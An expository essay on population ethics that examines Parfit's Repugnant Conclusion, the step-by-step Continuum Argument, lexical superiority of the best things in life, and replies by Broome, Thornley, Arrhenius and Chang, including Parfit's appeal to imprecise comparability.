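# The Continuum Argument for the Repugnant Conclusion and the view that the best things in life cannot be outweighed

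## The Repugnant Conclusion and Parfit's claim about the best things in life

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares possible worlds containing different numbers of people. Much of it grew out of the work of the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017), especially a result he called the Repugnant Conclusion, which he found unacceptable and had great trouble escaping. In the version Parfit discusses in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), for any world of many people with excellent lives, some far more populous world would be better, although everyone in it would have a life barely worth living. The name dates from 1984, but Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who noticed it in 1874.

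Population (n, w) is a population of n people who all have the same lifetime quality of life, w. Population (10 billion, 100) has a total well-being of one trillion. At level 1, where life is only just worth living, total well-being equals the number of people, so any population of more than one trillion has a greater total than the ten billion excellent lives. Similarly, a vast heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each can hold more milk than a few full bottles. On the utilitarian Total View, a greater total is always better, so the larger population is better.

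"Better" here describes outcomes, not anyone's conduct. An outcome is worse in this sense if more people suffer or die young. The comparison also holds other things equal, so the larger world contains no extra injustice, for example. Nobody could choose between these two populations, since the world's resources could not support the larger one, but Parfit thought this was irrelevant. Someone who believes that only preventing suffering matters must rank the painless destruction of all life on Earth as the best outcome, and they could not defend their view by adding that we can't bring this about.

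Some philosophers suspect that we find the conclusion repugnant only because we cannot imagine very large numbers. Parfit agreed that people make such mistakes, for example when they underestimate what natural selection can do in millions of years. But the belief here is that no number of lives barely worth living would be enough, and we can understand that without picturing any particular number. This shows that the belief is intelligible, but Parfit does not pursue whether we should trust an intuition about all numbers when our intuitions about particular large ones are so poor.

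### Why giving up totals is not enough

Parfit argued that dropping the Total View would not be enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because a much more modest belief also seems to lead to it. This belief, which he called the Simple View, is that whenever a person's life is worth living, that person's existence is good in itself and makes the world better in one respect. Even a life barely worth living therefore adds a little value. In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Fanciullo describes the worry that enough of these small additions would seem to add up to more than the value of any given number of excellent lives.

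The inference needs a further premise, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, call the Archimedean property: for any amount of one good, some amount of the other is at least as good. In their example, you prefer a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but enough extra days in Copenhagen would change your mind. The real numbers have a similar property, since any positive number added to itself enough times exceeds any other. Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, accordingly derives the Repugnant Conclusion from the claims that a life which is good for the person living it also makes the world better, and that enough lives which each make the world better can together be better than any population.

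Critical-level theorists reject the first claim. They hold that a life improves the world only if its quality is above some level well above that of a life barely worth living, and Parfit objected to what this implies about the lives in between. If those lives add nothing, it would be no worse if the people living them had lives barely worth living rather than lives that were nearly reasonably good (he called this the Callous Conclusion). If they make the world worse, enough people with nearly reasonably good lives would be worse than a smaller number of people whose lives were full of suffering. Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion; Parfit thought the name unfair but could not see how the view could be true. On diminishing-value views, every life worth living adds something, but each adds less than the one before, as in the series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, whose sum never passes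 1. Parfit objected that the badness of additional suffering does not diminish, and he saw no plausible way to let only the value of good lives diminish. If good lives can add only a limited amount and wretched lives subtract without limit, a population in which all but one person in a billion flourishes becomes worse than an empty world once it is large enough.

Parfit wanted to keep the Simple View, on which value never diminishes, and still deny that enough drab lives could outweigh the excellent ones. To do this, he needed to say what the drab lives lack.

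### Drab Z

Parfit labelled his worlds alphabetically, from A, where everyone has an excellent life, to Z, where an enormous population has lives barely worth living. A life can be barely worth living for different reasons, and Parfit distinguished three versions of Z.

In Short-Lived Z, people live only as long as some flowers bloom. An hour of ecstasy is good, but a life that lasts only an hour is too short to be a good life. Parfit found the Repugnant Conclusion significantly less repugnant when applied to this world, because people would still have some of the best things in life. In Roller-Coaster Z, people live as long as the people in A and have equally good things, but they also have so much that is bad that their lives are barely positive on balance. Parfit set this version aside because it raises questions of its own. One is presumably whether readers who recoil from Roller-Coaster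 Z are recoiling from the agonies. That possibility makes it a poor test of any claim about goods.

The version Parfit cared about is Drab Z, where lives contain nothing bad and very little good. He originally described these lives as consisting of muzak (bland recorded background music) and potatoes. By 2016 he thought this too simple. In such conditions, people like us might compose long poems in their heads or work on intellectual problems, and some political prisoners have lived fairly good lives in solitary confinement. Others would find the same conditions worse than nothing. So he asked readers to imagine beings psychologically much simpler than us. At the extreme, they are like the earliest sentient animals, with slight pleasures like those cows get from munching grass and lizards get from basking in the sun.

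Fanciullo thinks that most people picture Drab Z when they consider the Repugnant Conclusion. It is also the version most favourable to Parfit's answer, since it contains none of the best things in life.

### The Century of Ecstasy and the loss of the best things

Parfit first gave that answer thirty years earlier, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), where he approached it through a single life. Suppose you can either have another hundred years of extremely high quality, the Century of Ecstasy, or live for ever with nothing bad and nothing good except muzak and potatoes, the Drab Eternity. There is a simple argument for the Drab Eternity. The century has finite value. Each drab day adds the same small value, so the total grows without limit and eventually exceeds the value of the century.

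Parfit rejected this, and said he would prefer the century. Each drab day would be worth living, but no amount of that kind of value could be as good for him. He compared his claim to John Stuart Mill's claim that human pleasures differ in quality from those of a pig. Sidgwick had replied to Mill that any comparison of quality must come down to quantity. Parfit said that would follow if the value of all pleasures lay on one scale, which he denied. His argument won't persuade anyone who accepts the single scale, but it does show that many people will willingly accept what the denial implies, since they too would choose the century.

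Parfit then applied the same reasoning to whole worlds. By the best things in life he meant the best kinds of creative activity and aesthetic experience, the best relationships between people, and whatever else does most to make life worth living. In Z, people's lives are barely worth living and most of these good things have disappeared. To see how much their disappearance matters, he imagined a version of Z in which each person has one of the best experiences once in a lifetime and the rest is muzak and potatoes. He still found it hard to believe that this world would be better than one with ten billion excellent lives. But he found the belief less repugnant, which suggests that the disappearance of the best things explains much of our reaction to the ordinary Z.

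Parfit called this position Perfectionism and distinguished it from the Elitist View, that the condition of the best-off people matters most. One of his cases shows the difference. Suppose that the people in a larger world B are worse off than those in A only because they hear good music a few times in their lives, while people in A hear it often. Suppose also that the music in B is better. Parfit said that he would then no longer believe that B was worse. An elitist would have no reason to change his mind, since the best-off people are still in A. In a similar example from the 2016 paper, your life might contain better things than mine and still go worse because it is much shorter and contains fewer of them.

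In most of the cases central to the debate, though, a world that loses the best things in life also loses its best-off lives, because Parfit stipulated that people with lives of higher quality would also have more well-being. Distinguishing the best things from the best-off lives shows that Parfit had a different reason for his verdict than the elitist has. But where their verdicts agree, his view treats the worst-off people no better than the elitist's does.

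### Lexical superiority, weak and strong

In 2016 Parfit restated the view more formally. He called things of one kind lexically better than things of another kind when enough of the first would be better than any number of the second, even though more of the second would always be better, and by an amount that never diminishes. The word "lexically" refers to dictionary order, in which later letters cannot make up for a worse first letter. Applied to populations, the claim is that many lives of high quality would be better than any number of lives that, though worth living, were in certain ways much less good. This report calls this claim the best-things view. Parfit also kept the single-life version from 1986, with the new example that the best lives adults could live are lexically better than any life, however long, with only the pleasures of a baby who never develops.

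It can seem contradictory to say that the value of drab lives has no upper limit but can never reach the value of excellent ones. Parfit conceded that these two claims do contradict each other if goodness is a position on a single scale, and concluded that we should reject the single scale. Fanciullo concludes instead that anyone who holds a lexical view must amend the Simple View and stop saying that there is no limit.

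In a toy model from Thornley, each world has two numbers, the first for higher goods such as autonomy and meaning and the second for lower goods such as sensual pleasure. The first number determines the ranking, and the second only breaks ties. Adding drab lives raises the second number without limit, each life by the same amount, but a world with a larger first number still ranks higher. So Fanciullo is right that something is better than any quantity of drab life, and Parfit is right that the value each life adds need not shrink.

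The toy model goes further than Parfit did, however. In it, a single excellent life beats any number of drab ones. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz have names for the difference, which they trace to the philosopher James Griffin:

- *Weak superiority:* some number of excellent lives is better than any number of drab lives.
- *Strong superiority:* any number of excellent lives, even one, is better than any number of drab lives.

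Parfit's "enough" makes his claim the weak one, but it is still slightly stronger than he needs. To deny the Repugnant Conclusion, he needs only some number of excellent lives that no number of drab lives would be better than. He also claims that the excellent lives would be better than any number of drab ones.

Many people would like to accept weak superiority without accepting strong superiority. They would say that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, but not that a single excellent life is. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves that this position is hard to hold. He assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, an assumption that will matter throughout. A relation is transitive when, if X has it to Y and Y has it to Z, X must have it to Z. "Taller than" is transitive, for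 example, but "friend of" is not. Cato also assumes that "at least as good as" is complete, meaning that of any two things at least one is at least as good as the other, and that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse.

Now suppose that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of drab lives, but that one excellent life is not. Then some number of drab lives, say k, is at least as good as one excellent life. If we replace the excellent lives one at a time, each with k drab lives, we end up with ten billion times k drab lives that are at least as good as the ten billion excellent ones, which contradicts what we supposed.

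Parfit can avoid this result because he did not accept completeness. If one excellent life is not better than k drab lives, completeness implies that the k drab lives are at least as good. But Parfit thought that worlds so different in quality often are not comparable in this way. To stop at weak superiority, he therefore already has to rely on the claim about imprecise comparisons that he would also use against the stepwise argument.

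### From Mozart to muzak

Parfit saw the weak point of his view from the start. Cardinal Newman had held that no amount of pain could be as bad as the least sin, and pain and sin are at least very different kinds of thing. Mozart and muzak may seem just as different, but Parfit observed that Haydn is not far below Mozart, other music is not far below Haydn, and so on along a fairly smooth continuum. The same is true of friendships and most other good things. It is hard to believe that the best has more value than any amount of what is nearly as good, and most of us do not choose that way when we think about our own futures.

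Parfit replied in 1986 by rejecting the first in a series of imagined changes. In each change, the best-off people lose a little and an equally large group of worse-off people gain much more. The first change destroys Mozart's music, the second Haydn's, and later changes destroy Venice and then Verona. The best-off lose only a little when Mozart's music disappears because they get many extra performances of Haydn. A perfectionist can say that a change is for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, even when it brings a great net benefit to the people affected. Parfit saw that nobody could say this near the end of the series, where the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro* and the next change would leave an even worse one. If the claim is plausible anywhere, it is at the start, so we must reject the change that destroys Mozart's music.

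According to Perfectionism, if the world lost Mozart's music but kept Haydn, Venice and everything else, no gain to other people could make up for the loss. Parfit admitted that this view seemed to him "at times, crazy", though unlike the Elitist View it was not "morally monstrous", and he did not see how to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without it. He did not yet have an answer to someone who grants that each small loss of quality is worth accepting for a large enough gain in numbers, and who then concludes, by the transitivity of "better than", that Drab Z is better than A.

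## How the Continuum Argument works and whether it is valid

Parfit called the step-by-step argument from excellent lives to drab ones the Continuum Argument. Its main premise, which he labelled (A), is that for any world where many people have lives that are equally worth living, there is some much larger number of people whose existence would be better, even though their lives would all be slightly less worth living.

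Suppose ten billion people live at level 100. If we lower everyone's quality of life by one level and multiply the number of people by ten, there are 100 billion people at level 99. Another such step gives a trillion people at level 98. After 99 steps, 10^109 people (a 1 followed by 109 zeros) live at level 1, where life is barely worth living. If each world is better than the one before, then the last world is better than the first, because "better than" is transitive.

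Total well-being rises at every step, nearly tenfold at first and fivefold at the end. But people can accept the steps without caring about totals. They may think that having ten times as many wonderful lives justifies a loss hardly anyone would notice. The argument doesn't depend on the number ten, so anyone who finds it too small can multiply by a million instead.

### The premises in exact form

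Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, prefer the name "Sequence Argument", because the argument does not need a continuum. It needs only a finite list of levels. They derive the Repugnant Conclusion from the transitivity of "better than" and two further premises:

- *Quantity:* take any two positive levels of welfare, one slightly lower than the other. For any number of lives at the higher level, some greater number of lives at the lower level would be better.
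- *Finite Fine-grainedness:* a finite sequence of slight differences in welfare connects any two levels.

The argument starts with any population with very high welfare. Finite Fine-grainedness implies that a finite list of welfare levels leads from there down to a very low positive level. Quantity implies that, at each next level on the list, a large enough population is better than the one before. Transitivity then implies that the last population is better than the first, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument in this form is valid, so anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion must reject a premise. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, reject transitivity, but most people in this debate accept it.

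Finite Fine-grainedness is a modest assumption. It only rules out a gap in welfare so wide that no finite number of slight steps could cross it. A slight step might be a minor pain, or a life a minute or two shorter, and the steps need not all be the same size. The assumption allows welfare to vary continuously or in small units.

### What a lexical view implies about neighbours

Suppose that at every level, any number of lives is worse than some number of lives one level down. Then we could chain these comparisons together and find a number of drab lives better than ten billion excellent ones. So if ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, there must be a level where, for some number of lives, no number of lives just one level down would be better.

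Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show in *Millian Superiorities* (2005) that this much follows from transitivity alone. They call the relation minimal superiority. Weak superiority between neighbours also requires completeness. Strong superiority requires, in addition to both, Cato's assumption about replacing parts of a whole, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call Independence.

| If the first item has this relation to the last | some item has this relation to the next | assuming transitivity and |
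|---|---|---|
| Minimal superiority | Minimal superiority | nothing more |
| Weak superiority | Weak superiority | completeness |
| Strong superiority | Strong superiority | completeness and Independence |
| Weak superiority | Strong superiority | completeness and Independence |

Cato added the last row. The others come from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, who also use an example to show why strong superiority needs Independence. Three objects have values of 5, 3 and 2, and each further copy of an object adds half as much as the copy before. Copies of the worst object can never be worth more than 4 in total, so a single copy of the best is better than any number of them. But three copies of the middle object are worth 5.25, which is more than 5, and three copies of the worst are worth 3.5, which is more than 3. The best object is therefore strongly superior to the worst, although no object is strongly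 superior to the next best.

But weak superiority remains at both steps. Two copies of the best object are worth 7.5, and no number of copies of the middle one can be worth more than 6. Two copies of the middle one are worth 4.5, which is more than any number of copies of the worst can be worth. Adding more steps can make the break between neighbours less drastic, but it cannot remove it.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagreed with each other about what to conclude. One option is that small worsenings never add up to a radical difference, so many supposed superiorities are illusions. The other is that weak superiority is less radical than it sounds, and can hold between things that differ only slightly in value. This second option would help Parfit only if he also gave up completeness or Independence, because Cato's result shows that the break between neighbours is strong if both hold.

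### Thornley's dilemma, on both sides

Thornley makes the break vivid by describing the steps without evaluative words. Two neighbouring lives might be identical except for an extra second of pain in one of them. It is hard to deny that enough changes of this size can turn a wonderful life into one barely worth living.

He also assumes separability, the principle that people who exist in both of two populations, and are equally well off in each, don't affect how the populations compare. Suppose a single life is worse than a million slightly worse lives. Given separability and transitivity, we can replace each better life with a million slightly worse ones, one at a time, as in Cato's proof, so any number of the better lives is worse than a million times as many slightly worse lives. So if some number of the better lives is not worse than any number of the slightly worse ones, the same must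 be true of a single better life.

This gives the lexicalist two options. If completeness holds, one good life is better than any number of lives with an extra second of pain. If completeness fails, a large enough number of the slightly worse lives can be incommensurable with the one better life, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, but adding more of the worse lives can never make the larger population better. Thornley finds this unlike familiar cases of incommensurability. Suppose one job requires 40 hours a week and another requires a minute less. A higher salary might make the longer job incommensurable with the shorter one, but a still higher salary would make the longer job better.

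Thornley argues that we don't get rid of the problem by dropping lexical views and accepting that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh anything. Given separability and transitivity, any number of good lives is better than any number of bad ones. If we start with a long, turbulent life whose highs just outweigh its lows, and add one second of pain at a time until the life is bad, there must be a break somewhere in this series too. If completeness holds, one extra second turns a good life into one that is neutral or bad, and any number of lives without that second is better than any number of lives with it.

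The alternative is that there is a range of in-between lives whose addition makes a world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. Thornley also assumes that if two populations are incommensurable and we slightly improve or worsen one life in the first, we can keep them incommensurable by adding enough in-between lives to the second. He then improves many lives step by step to a good level, or worsens them to a bad one. It follows that for any Heaven and any Hell, some number of in-between lives is neither worse than Heaven nor better than Hell.

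So a sharp break between nearly identical lives is not by itself a reason to reject lexical views. But lexicalists who accept separability and that there are both good and bad lives have the same break between good and bad as their opponents, and need another among the good lives. The break between good and bad is also easier to explain, since adding a life stops being an improvement there.

### Broome's objection

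Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that Parfit's argument is invalid because premise (A) does not guarantee that the steps ever reach the bottom. For example, the levels 100, 95, 92.5, 91.25 and so on keep falling for ever, but they never reach 90 because each drop is half the size of the last. Broome uses the name "Continuum Fallacy" for the assumption that a falling sequence must eventually pass every lower level. He finds this fallacy in Temkin's series of pains from torture to a hangnail. His earlier paper, *No Argument against the Continuity of Value* (2010), made a similar objection to Dale Dorsey's argument about headaches and lives.

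Broome reads (A) as a principle he calls Substitution: for any population of good lives, there is a better population whose members have a lower quality of life. He leaves out Parfit's word "slightly" because it adds nothing. If some population with a lower quality of life is better, we can raise its members to just below the original level and it will be better still.

We can see the gap in the argument with an artificial ordering, meant only as an illustration. Let the value of Population (n, w) be

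w × n/(n + 1).

Nine people at level 100 score 90. To beat them at a lower level, we need at least this many people:

| Level | Smallest number of people who score more than 90 |
|---|---|
| 95 | 19 |
| 92 | 46 |
| 91 | 91 |
| 90.1 | 901 |
| 90 or below | no number is enough |

Substitution holds in this ordering. Any population of good lives scores less than its own level, so there is always a level between that score and the population's level, and enough people at that level would score higher than the original population. But the Repugnant Conclusion is false in this ordering, since no number of people at level 1 can score even 1.

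Broome presents the same point as a graph, with the number of people on the horizontal axis and their well-being on the vertical one. For any starting population, he draws a line around all the better populations, which he calls its better boundary. Substitution requires this boundary to keep falling as numbers grow, though it may have flat stretches. The boundary can still level off towards an asymptote, a line it approaches but never reaches. In the example, the boundary for nine people at level 100 is at 90 + 90/n, where n is the number of people, and the asymptote is at 90.

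The asymptote depends on the starting population. It is at 50 for one person at level 100, and at 99 for 99 people at that level. So there need not be one level that separates higher lives from lower ones. The ordering also contains no jumps, whereas in a strictly lexical ordering the smallest amount of a higher good can lift a population above countless others. Every population has a definite score, so the argument can fail even if all comparisons are precise. Broome concludes that answering the argument does not require imprecision, an objection that matters for Parfit's own reply.

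On this scale, each extra person adds less than the one before, as on the diminishing-value views that Parfit rejected. Broome denies that an asymptote implies diminishing value, because we could choose a different numerical scale on which each extra person adds the same amount. That can work for one level at a time, but no scale of real numbers can work for every level at once, because if each life at level 1 added the same positive amount, enough of those lives would exceed any finite score.

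### The order of the quantifiers

Substitution and Quantity are easy to confuse because they differ mainly in the order of "for any" and "there is". According to Substitution, for any population there is some loss of quality that enough extra people would outweigh. The size of that loss can depend on the population and can shrink with each step of the argument. But the argument needs a single size of loss that enough extra people would outweigh for every population.

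Broome compares this to one of Zeno's paradoxes. At every point in its flight, an arrow still has some distance to go, so it may seem that it never arrives. That would follow if some fixed distance always remained, but the remaining distance shrinks to nothing and the arrow hits the target.

In the illustrative ordering, nine people at level 100 can give up anything less than ten levels in exchange for a larger population. For 91 people at level 91, the limit is slightly less than one level. For ten billion people at level 100, the limit is about a hundred-millionth of a level, so the numbered sequence fails at its first step.

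The argument becomes valid again if we assume what Broome calls Sequential Substitution, which says that a finite sequence of populations leads from the very good one down to one whose lives are barely worth living, with each population better than the one before. Quantity and Finite Fine-grainedness together guarantee such a sequence. But Broome points out that Sequential Substitution is equivalent to the Repugnant Conclusion. The sequence entails the conclusion by transitivity, and if the conclusion is true, the first and last populations alone form such a sequence.

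Parfit commits the fallacy if we read premise (A) as Broome does. But immediately after stating (A), Parfit restates it as the claim that enough extra people could outweigh *any* slight loss of quality, and later he goes down through levels 99, 98 and 97. This restated claim is Quantity, which makes the argument valid when the steps are equal. Broome himself suggests that Parfit may not have clearly distinguished the two claims. The argument therefore needs the stronger premise, and Broome's objection leaves open whether that premise is true.

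### The price of an asymptote

To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in this way, we have to accept that no number of extra people can make up for some slight losses. In the illustrative ordering, 91 people at level 91 score just over 90.01. A population at level 90 always scores below 90, however large it is, so adding people can never make up for the drop of about one percent from level 91.

Another drawback of this ordering is that it violates Independence. Two people at level 90 score 60, while one person at level 91 scores only 45.5, so replacing one person at level 91 with two at level 90 is an improvement if nobody else exists. But if there are 91 people at level 91 and we replace each of them with two at level 90, the resulting 182 people score about 89.5, and the world is worse. According to Cato's result, any complete and transitive ordering with weak superiority but no strong superiority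 must violate Independence.

A different formula can move the break, but every finite sequence from top to bottom will still contain one. If we replace the 1 in n + 1 with ten billion, for example, the first two steps of the numbered sequence become improvements, but no number of people at level 97 is enough to make the third an improvement.

Broome thinks we should not be troubled by this. He says that Sequential Substitution should lose its appeal once we see that an asymptote is possible, and that our intuitions about it were never reliable. Many people don't find Substitution plausible, because they think adding people is neither good nor bad. For example, economists who assess road safety count the lives saved but not the children the survivors will later have. Those who do find Substitution plausible may not have noticed the change in the order of the quantifiers.

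This may explain why people accept Quantity when they hear it as a general principle, but it explains their judgments about particular steps less convincingly. Someone who compares 91 people at level 91 with a trillion people at level 90 does not have to keep track of any quantifiers. If she thinks the trillion would be better, and thinks the same about every other step, she has no reason to change her mind just because an asymptote is possible; she would need some reason to think there is one.

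### Denying small steps

One can also reject the argument by keeping Quantity and denying Finite Fine-grainedness. Teruji Thomas, in *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018), and Erik Carlson (2022) challenged this assumption. If the best lives contain higher goods that drab lives lack, the last of these goods must disappear at some point in any series, perhaps where a life stops being autonomous or meaningful. A lexicalist can say that this loss is large, however similar the lives on either side of it look. Then no finite series of slight losses leads from the best lives to drab ones, and Quantity can be true of every slight loss.

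Denying small steps has a considerable advantage. Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain plausible conditions, but his proofs assume Finite Fine-grainedness. As Thornley notes in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of finite fine-grainedness)*, a lexical view that denies this assumption can satisfy all the conditions in each theorem.

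This response and Broome's both accept that some descriptively tiny change cannot be outweighed, but they disagree about whether to call the resulting loss slight. Thornley therefore does not think that calling the loss serious solves the problem. We may agree that losing the last higher good is serious and still find it hard to believe that one second of pain could cause that loss.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson object that Thomas and Carlson overlooked lotteries. Suppose that losing the last higher good turns life L into a much worse life M. We can start with a certainty of L and raise the risk of M by one in a million at a time. Each step changes a person's prospects only slightly, and after a million steps M is certain, so a finite series of small differences connects the two lives.

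Suppose we count a chance of a higher good in proportion to its probability. The lexicalist's break then comes at the last step, where the chance falls from one in a million to zero. Before that step, each person has some chance of L, so more people can make up for a lower chance. At the last step, no number of people can make up for the loss. So one person with a one-in-a-million chance of a higher good would count for more than any number of people who are certain to live without it. A lexicalist could avoid this by ignoring very small chances, but then a slight change in probability would decide whether a chance counts at all.

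## Parfit's reply that neighbouring worlds are only imprecisely equal

Parfit's answer to the Continuum Argument begins with how we compare things in general. Some comparisons are precise. If two pains are equally intense and one lasts twice as long, the longer one can be twice as bad. But when two ordeals differ greatly in both length and intensity, there is no scale on which to weigh one against the other. Similarly, five minutes of ecstasy could not be exactly 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement. Comparisons outside ethics can also be imprecise, as when we ask which of two rooms is untidier or which of two mountains is harder to climb.

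Parfit's main example, which adapts an idea of the philosopher Ruth Chang, is a comparison of Einstein's genius with Bach's. Bach clearly had more genius than a typical bad scientist, and Einstein had more than a typical bad composer, so it is wrong to say that scientists can never be compared with composers. But realising this would not lead you to think that Einstein and Bach might be exactly equal. Parfit concludes that one of them was imprecisely greater or, more plausibly, that they were imprecisely equally great.

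### How transitivity fails

Two things are imprecisely equally good if neither is better than the other, but some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. Suppose being a fairly successful writer would be neither better nor worse for you than being a doctor. If the two lives were exactly equally good, any improvement in the writer's life would make it better than the doctor's. But being a slightly more successful writer may still be no better than being a doctor.

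In that case, being a fairly successful writer is not worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor is not worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet being a fairly successful writer is worse than being a slightly more successful one, so "not worse than" is not transitive. Read in the opposite direction, the example shows that "not better than" is not transitive either. "Better than" is still transitive.

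Parfit thought that people resist this because they picture goodness as a position on a line. If goodness were like that, then a thing that started out better than another and smoothly declined until it was worse would have to be exactly equal to it at some moment. But he thought the line was a bad picture for things that differ greatly in kind.

Parfit also denied that imprecision is a kind of ignorance. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, quotes a 1984 passage in which Parfit asked whether Proust or Keats must be the greater writer if they are not exactly equal. He answered that there could be no such precision even in principle, and called this kind of comparability "intrinsic, not the result of ignorance". His reply depends on this denial, because if the worlds in the sequence had an exact ranking that we merely did not know, "not worse than" would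 be transitive, and some step would involve a drastic break that we had failed to locate.

By 2016 Parfit also denied that the imprecision comes from vague concepts, arguing that we would still find it if we knew all the facts. He says little in support of this. His examples don't settle it, because someone who thinks that "greater genius" is vague, as "bald" is, can also explain why we hesitate to call Einstein and Bach exactly equal.

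Chang's argument in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* would help Parfit distinguish imprecise equality from indeterminacy. If a man is a borderline case of baldness and we have to classify him, we may as well toss a coin. But a coin toss would not settle whether we would make the world better by doubling a population of ten million people with comfortable lives while slightly lowering everyone's quality of life. The high stakes don't fully explain this, since a coin toss could not settle which of two poems should win a school prize either. Parfit allows some indeterminacy, but only around the edges of the ranges in which things are imprecisely equally good.

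### The sequence without precision

If all the comparisons in the sequence were precise, someone who rejected premise (A) would have to say that a slight loss of quality can outweigh any gain in numbers. Parfit agreed that this is very implausible. He proposed instead that

(D) the larger worlds would not be better than their neighbours, but would at most be imprecisely equally good.

On Parfit's view, 100 billion people at level 99 would be neither better nor worse than ten billion at level 100, and a trillion at level 98 would be neither better nor worse than the 100 billion at level 99. Since "not worse than" is not transitive, the last world can still be worse than the first. Arrhenius notes that it does not follow that the first and last worlds are imprecisely equally good.

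A simple ordering shows that these claims are consistent. Suppose one world is better than another if its quality of life is more than ten levels higher, or if its quality of life and population are both at least as high and one of them is higher. "Better than" is then transitive. No larger population at level 99 is better or worse than ten billion people at level 100, but every population at level 89 is worse.

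This ordering still has a break. As we go down from level 100, we eventually reach a world that is worse than the first, although the world just above it is not. Parfit can appeal to indeterminacy here. The break is less drastic than in a precise lexical ordering, because the worlds just above it are not better than the first world.

(D) nevertheless goes further than the careers example. A slightly more successful writer may have a life no better than a doctor's, but a much more successful one may well have a better life. Chang therefore asks why we can't keep improving the larger world until it is better than its neighbour, and then rebuild the sequence. Her earlier paper suggests part of an answer. It argues that imprecise equality is not a kind of equality, so a small improvement need not make the larger world better than its neighbour. But (D) implies that adding people would not make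 it better, however many we added. Parfit needs incommensurability that persists however many people we add, and none of his examples shows this.

Chang also doubts that lexical superiority can answer every argument of this form. Suppose we start with 1,000 people who have upper-class lives, and at each step we add one person and slightly lower everyone's quality of life. After fifty steps we have 1,050 people with lower-class lives. That seems worse, even to someone who thinks that a large enough number of lower-class lives would be better. But some steps probably don't look like improvements. The population grows by only five percent in total, so total well-being falls if well-being per person drops by more than about five percent.

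### Lives that stop developing

Parfit gives a more natural series than the numbered levels. Children develop gradually, but over the years they acquire wholly new abilities. We can imagine human beings who stop developing at some age and then live the best lives possible for them. A continuum argument could start with many adults living the best possible adult lives, and replace them with ever more people who stopped developing ever earlier. It would end with the claim that a world with enough people who never develop beyond the newborn stage would be better than the world of adults. Parfit found this conclusion repugnant too.

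He thought we could accept both of these claims:

- *(B)* The best lives of adults are not lexically better than the best lives of people who stop developing at 12, which are not lexically better than the best lives of people who stop at 11, and so on down to age 1.
- *(C)* The best lives of adults are lexically better than the best lives of people who stop developing as babies or young children.

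According to (B), for any number of adult lives, there is some number of lives that stop developing at 12 which the adult lives are not better than. For that number of lives, there is some number of lives that stop at 11 which they are not better than, and so on. If "not better than" were transitive, we could link these claims and conclude that no number of adult lives would be better than every number of babies' lives, which would contradict (C). If the comparisons are imprecise, we can't link the claims, so (B) and (C) can both be true.

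This series makes it easier to believe that a difference in kind can emerge without any sudden change. Nobody can name the birthday on which a child becomes capable of deep friendship, but adults have such friendships and babies don't. However, (D) would require that a million or a billion extra people at age 11 could never be better than the people at 12, and the series gives less support to that claim.

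### When does an argument fail?

According to Parfit, an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion. He thought (D) was less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, so he concluded that the Continuum Argument fails.

He also tried to explain why premise (A) can seem more plausible than (D). When we assess (A), we consider only one of the many small steps that lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. He compared this to the way each of our acts may seem to affect the atmosphere too little to be wrong, though together they overheat it. But someone who accepts (A) can count each small loss in full and think that the extra people more than make up for it, whereas nothing makes up for the damage in the climate case.

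The test does give some people a reason to deny a premise. If you see that the premises entail the Repugnant Conclusion, and you are more confident that it is false than that all the premises are true, you should reject at least one of them. But your reason is that the conclusion is repugnant, and you had that reason before you heard about imprecision. Imprecision adds a way to reject premise (A) consistently, without saying that a slight loss of quality makes every larger world worse. It won't persuade anyone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept than (D).

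We also can't use the test to decide which premise to reject. Arrhenius, who credits the point to James Goodrich, observes that a claim can be less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion without being the least implausible way to avoid it. Broome's asymptote, for instance, is another way to avoid it. To prefer (D), we need an independent reason to think that neighbouring worlds are imprecisely comparable.

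Parfit changed his mind about that reason. In an earlier lecture he suggested that a difference in numbers is enough to make two worlds less precisely comparable. But Arrhenius and Stefánsson point out that if populations of different sizes were always incommensurable, a Stone Age population whose members mostly led miserable lives would be no worse than a huge population living in luxury. Arrhenius recalls that he criticised Parfit's suggestion in a paper for the same journal issue, and that Parfit replaced it at the last minute. In the published version, imprecision comes from a conflict between values, since more people have good lives in the larger world but the best things in those lives are not as good.

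### Sequences that keep the best things

Arrhenius thinks that this reply "might work" against the simple sequence if the best things in life disappear along the sequence. But a life can also get worse because it contains more suffering. A person might have sixty splendid years and then twenty years of suffering so horrible that the life as a whole is barely worth living. A sequence in which lives get worse this way would end in Roller-Coaster Z, where people still have all the best things.

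Parfit had set this world aside, but Arrhenius argues that he should not have. Suppose that imprecision does not block this sequence, so Roller-Coaster Z is better than the first world, A. Now imagine a Drab Z of the same size in which everyone is slightly better off than in Roller-Coaster Z, though their lives are still barely worth living. Drab Z seems undeniably better than Roller-Coaster Z. It would then also be better than A, which is the conclusion Parfit wanted to avoid. He could try to find imprecision in the first sequence as well, perhaps because more good lives come with more suffering. But then the loss of the best things would no longer explain why the worlds are imprecisely comparable.

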